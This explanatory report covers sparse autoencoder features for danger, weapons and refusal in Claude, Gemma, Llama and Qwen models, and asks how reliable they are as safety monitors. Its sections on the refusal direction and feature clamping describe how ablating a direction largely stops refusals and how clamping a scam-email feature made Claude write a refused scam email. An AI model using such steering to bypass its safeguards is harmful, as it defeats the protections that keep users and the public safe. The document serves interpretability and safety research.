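# Sparse autoencoder features for danger, weapons and harmful content in language models

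## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and how is it read and changed?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to break a large language model's internal activity into simpler parts. At any moment, that activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and many features track something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's production models. Some of the millions of features they found respond to text about biological weapons, drug manufacture, fraud and violence. Other groups have since looked for similar features in open models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama.

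In this report, a danger feature is one whose strongest examples concern weapons, violence, crime, abuse or harm in general. A refusal feature is one that, when changed, directly alters whether the model refuses a request, whatever the request is about. A feature can meet only one of these definitions, because the first depends on what the feature responds to and the second on what it does. Templeton and colleagues hope that developers could use features inside the model to detect and stop help with, say, a bioweapon, but they say their work does not yet show that any feature is useful for safety.

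### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds that update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

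Each layer adds its output to the stream, so that output becomes part of the input to every later layer. An experimenter who changes the stream at one layer therefore changes the input to all the layers after it. All the interventions described below depend on this.

### Why a model may hold more concepts than dimensions

The number of entries in the vector is its dimension. If each concept needed its own entry, a model with a few thousand dimensions could represent only a few thousand concepts, far fewer than these models evidently represent. The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, and the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more of these directions than it has dimensions by letting them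 overlap slightly.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. If the colours are arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each has an overlap of −1/2 with each of the others. When only red is present, at strength 1, reading along the three arrows gives 1 for red and −1/2 for green and blue, and treating negative values as zero gives exactly the right answer. When red and green are both present at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both colours are detected, but at half their true strength. Packing concepts this way therefore causes almost no error as long as they rarely occur together.

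*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off in the general theory. When features are sparse, a nonlinear readout can suppress the interference, but it also shrinks the values it keeps. A purely linear readout that must work for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of how many are active.

The idea that real language models work this way is widely used, but the evidence for it is limited. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small trained networks but said it was quite unclear how much carries over to real ones. Templeton and colleagues call the theory useful in practice but not much tested. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* also cites recent work in which some interpretable features seem to have a more complicated shape than a single direction. A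 standard SAE represents features only as single directions, so if "danger" occupies a curved or many-sided region, the SAE will split it into several features.

### The encoder, the reconstruction and the loss

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the residual stream at one token, a vector of $D$ numbers. Anthropic rescaled the activity beforehand so that the squared length of $\mathbf{x}$ is $D$ on average. The dictionary has $F$ features, with $F$ much larger than $D$. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

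$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for feature $i$, and the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The learned number $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts this sum and acts as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature's activation is either zero or positive.

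The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the stream from those numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

$\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a learned constant vector, and $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the vector that feature $i$ contributes when it is active. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

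$$\text{loss} = \text{average of}\ \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \ell_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

The average is over the training data. $x_j$ and $\hat{x}_j$ are the $j$-th entries of the stream and of its reconstruction, and $\ell_i$ is the length of the vector $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$. The first sum is the squared distance between the stream and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on feature activity, weighted by $\lambda$, which Anthropic set to 5. Without this penalty, the SAE would reconstruct the stream from thousands of slightly active features that nobody could interpret. The penalty includes $\ell_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening the vector to match, without changing the reconstruction.

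The feature's direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$, is its vector scaled to length 1. Its activation, as Templeton and colleagues use the term, is $a_i = \ell_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which includes the vector's original length $\ell_i$.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all trained on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers expected to find abstract concepts there, and the residual stream takes less compute to work with than the inner parts of a layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, roughly 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were never active, which leaves about 12 million working features in the largest.

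### What the reconstruction leaves out

In each of the three dictionaries, the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The difference between the activity and its reconstruction, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the reconstruction error. Later layers of the model still receive this error, but a search through the features for signs of danger will miss anything in it.

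Some concepts have no feature of their own. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, yet even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, whether a concept had a feature depended on how often the word occurs in text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. An obscure toxin could therefore easily lack its own feature, though several broader features could still represent it in combination.

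Dictionary size also affects how finely an SAE divides a concept into features. A single "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. A model may therefore have no single definitive bioweapons feature, since the features found depend on the dictionary.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. The Claude SAEs were trained without any conversations in the user-and-assistant format. The situation with the open models is similar. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs trained on the base models, before any chat or safety training. Earlier work had found that such SAEs transfer well, and the paper's own checks agreed. Still, the SAEs learned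 their features from general text, and requests to a chatbot are slightly different from that text.

### How a feature gets its name

Training gives a feature a direction and a set of weights, but no name. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages where the feature is most active. Anthropic used two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, and displayed examples from each feature's top 20. To check weaker responses, it also sampled passages at random from bands of activation between zero and the maximum. When there are millions of features, a language model usually describes what the top passages have in common. Claude wrote most of the short descriptions in Anthropic's list of safety-relevant features. For open models, descriptions commonly come from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash,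 Yeo and colleagues, 2025) took its descriptions from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written them from top-activating samples.

A label is therefore a guess about a feature, based on the examples that activate it most strongly. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, so it could have been a feature for Python or for typing errors. The researchers found that it was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, two other programming languages, but not on a typing error in ordinary English. It was also active on division by zero and invalid inputs in code with no misspellings. The label "errors in code" fit all these results, though the researchers suspected that many other features cover other kinds of error.

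Few labels get that much attention, but a model can grade them with less effort. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus about a thousand passages for each of four features and had it rate how well the label fit, from 0 (unrelated to the passage) to 3 (a clean fit with the highlighted text). Strong activations scored well, but weak ones matched the labels less closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They deliberately chose features with simple meanings, so the result is close to a best case.

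This kind of check measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Sensitivity is at least as important for catching dangerous requests, because a feature whose label is correct every time it is active can still miss most of those requests.

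A label can also mislead about how a feature affects the model's output, and reading more examples would not reveal this. A feature could respond reliably to something and have no effect on the output, or have an effect unrelated to its label. When Prakash and colleagues searched for features that matter for refusal, some had labels about harm and violence, but most had labels about programming constructs and punctuation. They suggest that the text used to create the labels may explain this, or that the features really do encode grammar. The labels alone can't show which explanation is right, which is why much of this research involves changing a feature and observing what the model does.

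### Changing a feature

The standard procedure splits the stream into two parts, $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \text{error}$. The experimenter changes one activation inside $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, leaves the error as it was, adds the two together again and lets the later layers run. Keeping the error matters. If the experimenter passed on only the reconstruction, the model would lose up to a third of the variance in its activity at that layer, and nobody could tell the effect of the feature from the effect of the loss. With the error kept, everything except the chosen feature cancels. Changing the activation of feature $i$ from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ gives

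$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (a_i' - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

so every intervention on a single feature amounts to a push along one direction. The methods differ in how far they push and on which tokens.

*Clamping* holds a feature's activation at a chosen value regardless of the text. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token, setting the value as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation, typically between −10 and 10. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, so a feature changed alone needs a larger value to have the same effect. At around 100 times the maximum, the output became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

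*Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. *Negative scaling* multiplies it by a negative number, which subtracts the feature's direction from the stream. The encoder never produces a negative activation, so a negative value is meaningful only as an intervention that moves the stream in the opposite direction.

For example, a hypothetical feature with direction $\mathbf{d}$ might have an activation of 2 on a given token and a maximum activation of 8 across the dataset. Five times that maximum is 40.

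| Intervention | New activation where it was 2 | Change to the stream there | Change where the feature was silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $-2\mathbf{d}$ | none |
| Negative scaling by −1 | −2 | $-4\mathbf{d}$ | none |
| Clamping to five times the maximum | 40 | $+38\mathbf{d}$ | $+40\mathbf{d}$ |

As a three-dimensional example, suppose the stream is $\mathbf{x} = (3, 1, 2)$, the feature's direction is $\mathbf{d} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and its activation is 2. Zero ablation gives (1.8, −0.6, 2), and negative scaling by −1 gives (0.6, −2.2, 2). Clamping to 40 adds $38\mathbf{d}$ and gives (25.8, 31.4, 2), which is about eleven times as long as the original and points almost entirely along $\mathbf{d}$. A real stream has far more dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and Anthropic's rescaling, its typical length would be 64, so a push of 38 would be large but would not overwhelm the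 rest of the stream.

The last column explains much of what happens in later experiments. Most features are inactive on most tokens. An inactive feature's activation is already zero, so setting it to zero or multiplying it by −1 changes nothing. Of the three interventions, only clamping to a nonzero value changes the activation on those tokens. A null result from zero ablation may therefore mean either that the feature does not matter or that it was not active.

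A feature that is silent in an ordinary run may not stay silent when an experiment changes several layers. Prakash and colleagues found features that were inactive, and so contributed nothing, until other features in earlier layers were ablated.

Zero ablation is a mild intervention even where the feature is active. In the small example, the stream's component along $\mathbf{d}$ is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and zeroing the feature removes 2 of it. The remaining 0.6 comes from overlapping features, the constant vector and the error. In real SAEs, zeroing a feature probably leaves more behind than it should, because the penalty on activity during training makes SAEs systematically underestimate activations, a known fault called shrinkage. This may partly explain why Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that zero ablation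 was ineffective at removing biology knowledge from Gemma models and that negative scaling was necessary.

Their term covers a slightly different operation from the one in the table. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), the earlier method set the feature to a fixed negative value wherever it was active and left zeros unchanged. In the invented example, a fixed value of −8 would change the stream by −10$\mathbf{d}$ on the active token and leave it unchanged on an inactive one. Multiplication changes strong activations most, whereas a fixed value brings every active token to the same level, so a faint and possibly mistaken activation is changed nearly as much as a strong one. The 2025 paper also reports that exact zeros were rare in its own setting, in which case the experimenter must choose a threshold for counting a feature as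 "active".

### Estimating an effect without making the change

Ablating features one at a time is slow. A passage of 100 tokens with 300 active features on each would need 30,000 separate runs of the model. Attribution replaces them with an estimate. The experimenter picks two possible next tokens, for example the right answer and a plausible wrong one, and computes the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ of the difference between their logits with respect to the residual stream. The gradient tells how much the difference would move for a small nudge in any direction. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

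$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

This is a linear estimate of how much the difference would fall if the feature were set to zero. If $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}$ is 0.3 in the example above, the attribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model are enough to compute the attribution for every feature.

Templeton and colleagues tested attribution on an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, comparing "Sacramento" with "Albany" as completions. The five features with the highest attributions concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, and the same five had the largest effects when the group ablated each active feature in turn. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation with the true effect of ablation was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for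 activation. This evidence is limited to two prompts, and the researchers call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked.

The linear approximation holds only near the starting point. It would predict a rise of 11.4 for clamping to 40, but there is no reason to trust that number. An inactive feature always gets an attribution of zero, so the method misses the backup features that Prakash and colleagues describe. The choice of comparison token also changes which features rank highest. Yeo and colleagues stress that attribution is harder to use for refusals because it concerns a single next token, while a refusal is a whole reply. For example, a model can open with "I" and still go on to help.

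### The refusal direction

Much of the later work on refusal features builds on a result that didn't involve an SAE. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a refusal direction. In each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction that affected refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, a Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

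The intervention works both ways in every model tested, which is strong evidence that something along this direction controls refusal. It is still unclear what that something is, because the harmful and harmless instructions differ in content as well as in the replies they get, and the subtraction captures both differences. Arditi and colleagues say that "refusal direction" describes a function, and that the direction might represent harm or danger, or nothing with a simple name.

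Later studies have complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions in which each direction can mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safeguards, keeps it from refusing.

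An SAE feature and the refusal direction are both directions in the same space, and researchers can push along either. The refusal direction is a difference of averages, so someone must decide beforehand which two sets of text to contrast, whereas an SAE produces its millions of directions without being told what to look for. Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven concepts for which feature steering had worked, building each difference of averages from only one or two examples. The difference steered the model about as well as the feature for two concepts and did not work usefully for the other five. This comparison favored the SAE, as they more or less concede, and differences of averages may do as well or better with larger sets of examples.

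For refusal, larger sets of examples are easy to get, and the simple direction became the benchmark. Yeo and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what a set of features can achieve. Both they and Prakash and colleagues start by searching among features that point roughly the same way as the refusal direction. This keeps out irrelevant features, but it assumes that the relevant ones align with that direction. A danger feature that influences refusal but points in a quite different direction is unlikely to be among the first candidates.

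## Which danger features have been found, and in which models?

An appendix to "Scaling Monosemanticity" lists many danger features, all from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues give each feature a number and a one-line description. For instance, 34M/25499719 is feature 25,499,719 in the dictionary with about 34 million entries. The three groups most directly related to danger are dangerous or criminal behavior (11 features), weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks (14), and toxicity, hate and abuse (6). Of these 31 features, 25 come from the 34-million dictionary, 6 from the 1-million dictionary, and none from the 4-million dictionary.

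The counts depend heavily on where the researchers looked. They couldn't inspect millions of features one by one, so they searched for topics that seemed relevant to safety and listed what they found. They think they have probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains, even counting only the middle layer.

### From harm in general to a single disease

The entries differ a lot in breadth. This selection runs from the broadest to the narrowest, with the descriptions shortened.

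| Breadth | What the feature responds to | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | Harm and abuse, including drugs, credit card theft and sexual exploitation of minors | 1M |
| Harm in general | Violence, illegality, discrimination, sexual content and other unethical matters | 34M |
| Crime in general | Criminal behavior of various kinds | 1M |
| Several kinds of weapon | Terrorists or states acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 34M |
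| One kind of weapon | Biological weapons and warfare | 1M |
| One kind of weapon | Bomb-making, explosives, improvised weapons and terrorist tactics | 34M |
| One activity | Modifying viruses so that they spread more easily or cause worse disease | 34M |
| One class of substance | Nerve agents and other chemical weapons | 34M |
| One disease | Smallpox | 34M |

The appendix lists the feature in the top row under power-seeking, but its description closely matches a general harm feature that the researchers discuss elsewhere without giving its number. The two are probably the same. The researchers found the general harm feature while tracing why Claude refused a request about making methamphetamine, and they did not link to its examples because the content was so unpleasant.

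Many of the narrow features respond to subjects that can also come up in harmless text. The description of the smallpox feature would fit a history lesson about smallpox as well as a plan to release the virus. Another feature covers chemicals, hazardous materials and toxic substances, a description that would also fit the warning label on a bottle of bleach. Fewer descriptions concern dangerous actions, such as making drugs or enriching material for a nuclear weapon.

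Most entries in the toxicity group concern slurs, profanity, and insults aimed at minorities and religions. A politely worded question about nerve agents contains no such language, so monitoring a model for dangerous requests would require features from several groups. These would probably include the short group on software exploits, which covers phishing and backdoors in code.

### Feature splitting

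The list also seems to show feature splitting, in which a single feature in a smaller dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as happened with Claude's San Francisco feature. The list includes one feature for biological weapons and warfare from the 1-million dictionary, and eight from the 34-million dictionary whose descriptions concern biological weapons or dangerous viruses. Of those eight, one covers use by terrorist groups, one accidental release or misuse, one smallpox, two the engineering of viruses, and three biological weapons more generally. Similarly, a feature for making weapons or drugs in the 1-million dictionary has several narrower relatives in the 34-million one, including features for drug-making, bomb-making, and the chemical precursors of drugs and explosives.

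New features should count as a split of an old one only if they have related meanings and point in nearly the same direction as it does. Templeton and colleagues showed both for San Francisco features. For the danger features, the appendix describes them but doesn't compare their directions, so splitting is a reasonable guess that hasn't been measured. Some of the narrow features could instead be new. The researchers found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the same neighborhood of the smallest one, and the smallpox feature could be another example.

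A larger dictionary can still have broad features. The 34-million-feature dictionary has one for violence, malice, extremism, hatred and threats, even though the 1-million-feature dictionary already had a narrow one for the steps involved in building a nuclear weapon.

Splitting makes it harder to detect dangerous content with a single feature. A small dictionary might have one bioweapons feature that is active on every passage about biological weapons, while a larger dictionary might have eight, each active on only some of those passages. A related problem, feature absorption, can leave gaps in a feature that looks general. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as specific features taking over part of the activation of broader ones. If this happened here, a general bioweapons feature could be weak or inactive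 on a passage about smallpox because the smallpox feature was active instead. He and colleagues suggest absorption as one possible reason why some of their larger dictionaries reconstructed a model's activity less reliably than smaller ones. Absorption may not affect the Claude features, but the possibility is a reason to check a broad feature on narrow cases before relying on it.

### One feature with two names

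In its main text, "Scaling Monosemanticity" (Templeton et al.) uses feature 34M/25499719 as the example of a bioweapons feature and describes it as related to the production of biological weapons. The appendix describes the same feature as "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons".

These claims are different. A feature for production might distinguish someone trying to make a weapon from someone worried about one, while a feature for discussion of the threat would be active for both, and perhaps most active for the worried person. The sample passages fit the appendix's description better. They discuss why terrorists might use biological agents, how hard an attack would be to detect, and how many disease-causing agents could serve as weapons. They read like public health or security briefings, and none of the short extracts gives instructions for producing anything.

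Feature 34M/29589962 also sounds more alarming in the main text than in the appendix. The main text describes it as a feature for coups and "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. In the appendix, it covers people who reveal their true goals after a triggering event, and the sample passages include complaints about online platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate a market.

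Both names are short summaries of the same evidence, and neither has to be dishonest. But a reader who saw only the main text could easily conclude that Claude has an internal detector for people making bioweapons, which the passages don't support. The main text also presents no experiment in which the researchers changed this feature. They did run one on the scam-email feature, and clamping it made Claude write a scam email it would normally refuse to write.

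### How researchers find danger features

The simplest way to find a feature is to run one relevant passage through the model and see which features are most active on its important words. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features in Claude 3 Sonnet included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Automatic descriptions help a person sort through these quickly. But the most active features often concern punctuation, grammar or particular words unrelated to the topic.

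Templeton and colleagues reduced this problem by using sets of passages. They kept the features that were active on every passage about a concept, then removed those that were also active on similar passages without it. They sometimes had Claude write the passages. A researcher looking for a bioweapons feature could use passages about weaponized disease for the first set and passages about ordinary disease research for the second. For unsafe code, the team also trained a simple classifier on feature activity in secure and insecure programs, then looked at which features separated the two.

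The Qwen Team at Alibaba describe a graded version of the same idea in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the report on their own SAEs. Instead of requiring a feature to be on or off, they compare its average activation in the two sets:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{average of } a_i \text{ on positive examples} \;-\; \text{average of } a_i \text{ on negative examples}$$

If a feature averages 4.0 on passages about weaponized disease and 3.5 on passages about ordinary disease, its score is the difference, 0.5. Another feature might average 1.2 on the weapons passages and zero on the others, and so score 1.2. The second feature ranks higher because it separates the two sets better. The ranking depends on the negative examples. If they were about cookery instead, the first feature would score 4.0 and rank higher, though it might be a feature for disease rather than weapons.

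Researchers can also start from a feature they already have and look at its neighbors. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which for two directions of length 1 is their dot product, $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Templeton and colleagues looked near an immunology feature in Claude and found features for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and techniques such as vaccination, with a cluster about legal immunity further away. Closeness therefore indicates a related subject, and the neighbors of a bioweapons feature may well include features for ordinary microbiology.

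All of these methods find features that respond to dangerous text, or that resemble features which do. Attribution, the gradient-based estimate explained earlier, finds features that influence a particular output. The two approaches can find very different features. In the example about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature was 97th, yet both were among the five with the largest effects. The ten features with the largest effects included only three of the ten most active, but eight of the ten with the highest attributions. An attribution search found the general harm feature, which had the highest attribution for the word "cannot" in Claude's reply to the methamphetamine request.

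He and colleagues searched for refusal features by running a single exchange through the model, in which a user asked for help with hacking and the assistant refused. They kept only the feature activity on the assistant's tokens. From the features that were active on at least five of those tokens, they chose the one that worked best when they used it to change the model's behavior. This procedure doesn't look for features that recognize hacking, since it leaves out the user's request, where such features would most likely be active.

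### The open dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, so outside researchers can't run these searches on it and instead use dictionaries that other groups have released for open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) covers the Gemma 2 family. For the smallest model, it also includes transcoders, which predict the output of one component of a layer from that component's input, whereas sparse autoencoders reconstruct their own input. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) cites a 2025 technical report on it by McDougall and colleagues. The table combines the comparison by He and colleagues with details from *Qwen-Scope*. The last row is He and colleagues' own release.

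| Release | Models | Text used for training | Features per dictionary | Activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, a public collection | 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 family | Proprietary | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 family | Proprietary | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | In-house pretraining data | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK |
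| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | FineWeb-Edu, filtered educational text | 16,000 or 65,000 | JumpReLU |

The activation rule decides which features count as present. The Claude SAEs used ReLU, which keeps every positive value. JumpReLU gives each feature $i$ its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and sets anything at or below it to zero:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

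Here $z_i$ is the feature's raw value before the rule is applied. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and drops the rest. In Qwen-Scope, $k$ is 50 or 100. Suppose a chemistry feature has a raw value of 5 on some token, a laboratory feature 3 and a nerve-agent feature 0.8. ReLU would keep all three. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 would drop the nerve-agent feature, and so would TopK with $k = 2$. On another token where the chemistry and laboratory features were inactive, TopK would keep the same value of 0.8. So TopK can drop a weak sign of danger because other features are stronger on that token. But weak activations are often the least reliable, and Templeton and colleagues observed that setting them to zero can make a feature more specific with little loss in reconstruction.

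The most important difference from the Claude dictionaries is probably size. The largest Qwen-Scope dictionary has 131,072 features, and Claude's largest has 256 times as many. In Claude's dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of working features. If the same rule holds for the much smaller open dictionaries, which is uncertain, a concept would need to occur about once every 130,000 tokens, or roughly once per novel, to have an even chance. Violence comes up far more often than that, but individual nerve agents almost certainly come up less often.

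The open releases partly make up for this by covering every layer. Qwen-Scope has a dictionary of about 80,000 features for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, or more than 5 million in total, at each setting of $k$. But each dictionary has the same size limit, and those for neighboring layers probably repeat many common concepts. A search of an open dictionary should therefore find mostly broad danger features.

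The biology features that Farrell and colleagues suppressed in Gemma are broader than a feature for smallpox would be, as are the harm and violence labels that Prakash and colleagues found while searching for refusal features. The Qwen Team use toxicity features to classify text in several languages, and descriptions of safety-related features to generate new training examples. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B each have one refusal feature reported by He and colleagues, who did not label features automatically or look for danger features.

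None of the Claude 3 Sonnet numbers carry over to later Claude models, since each dictionary describes one layer of one model. There is some evidence about refusal in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) cites work on that model by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) and on Gemma 2 by Ferrando and colleagues (2025). Both groups found features for familiar people and things that suppress refusals. These refusals are admissions of ignorance, though, so the features may have nothing to do with danger.

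### Do dictionaries made from ordinary text miss what a chat model does?

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may have been trained on a base model instead of the chat version, or on ordinary documents instead of conversations. Either difference could make it miss something that a chat model computes when a user asks for a bomb recipe.

Many of the open dictionaries differ in both ways. In Qwen-Scope, the SAEs for all seven models except Qwen3.5-27B come from base versions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 2B and 9B releases for Gemma 2 that have "pt", for "pretrained", in their names. The Claude SAEs come from the finished chat model, so they differ only in the second way, because their training text contained no conversations with an assistant.

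Kazei took a refusal feature from the Qwen-Scope SAE for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and added its direction to the activations of the chat version. He tested this on 30 questions about facts the chat model didn't know. Without the change, the model gave wrong answers. With it, the most likely first token was the start of a refusal for all 30 questions, so the base model's feature still had an effect after chat training.

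The same experiments also show that this kind of success proves little. Only about a third of the refusal openings led to real refusals, and Kazei got the same rate by forcing the model to begin with the opening words. He also compared three directions that produced refusal openings: the SAE feature, one from a trained classifier, and one he optimized directly. They were between 50 and 81 degrees apart. If directions that far apart can all have this effect, finding a feature that has it is weak evidence that the dictionary has captured how the chat model represents refusal. The questions were also unanswerable rather than harmful, so a refusal to help with explosives could involve different features.

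Kazei's breakdown of the refusal direction suggests why a dictionary trained on ordinary text can work. The SAE represented the direction as a mixture of features for the standard opening, apologies, official language and hedging. These are all common in ordinary text, so the base model already represented them. If chat training had created something with no counterpart in ordinary text, such as a category defined only in a company's safety policy, the dictionary would have to approximate it with unrelated features or leave it in the reconstruction error.

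Evidence from Claude is more encouraging, because some features respond to kinds of input that were missing from the SAE's training data. The general harm feature was active in a conversation, although its SAE was not trained on any conversations. Some features also respond to images, although the SAE was trained only on text. For example, a feature for backdoors in code was active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a concealed USB drive. Templeton and colleagues hope that if the training text discusses a danger in the abstract, the SAE will also detect specific instances of it. They call the observations behind this hope very preliminary. The observations also include only cases in which a feature responded, so they do not show how many dangerous requests have no suitable feature.

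The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs were trained on the activity of chat models, which He and colleagues argue are closer to what people actually use. The refusal features they selected raised refusals in both models, on safe requests as well as unsafe ones. Because they chose each feature for its effect on behavior, this result doesn't show that a dictionary trained on a base model would have done worse. They compared their release with Qwen-Scope only by specifications, such as the layers and training text, and not by the features each contains.

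He and colleagues trained their SAEs on FineWeb-Edu, which may also be a poor choice for studying danger. It is a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, and the filter probably removes a lot of scams, slurs and advice on making drugs. SAEs tend to lack features for things that are rare in their training text, so these SAEs could have fewer danger features than ones trained on unfiltered text, even though they come from chat models. For Qwen3-8B, He and colleagues have so far covered only the first 9 of 36 layers, well short of the middle of the model, where Anthropic expected to find abstract concepts. They tested how well the SAEs reconstruct activity on held-out FineWeb-Edu pages, so the scores don't measure how well the SAEs would capture a conversation about explosives.

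## How reliably do these features pick out dangerous requests?

A feature labeled "biological weapons" might be active on any text about dangerous pathogens. It might instead respond to descriptions of danger, such as a news report on an anthrax attack, or to requests for harmful help. A safety monitor, which watches a deployed model for misuse, should raise an alarm only for requests for harmful help.

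A feature that tracks subject matter will cause false alarms for medical students and vaccine researchers, and one that tracks talk of danger will cause them for journalists and people who work to prevent attacks. The bioweapons feature from Claude 3 Sonnet seems to track talk of danger, judging by its sample passages.

Because dangerous requests are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a classifier built on SAE features, with an alarm threshold chosen so that at most 5% of benign prompts exceed it. If a chatbot received a million requests and 100 of them were harmful, a 5% rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

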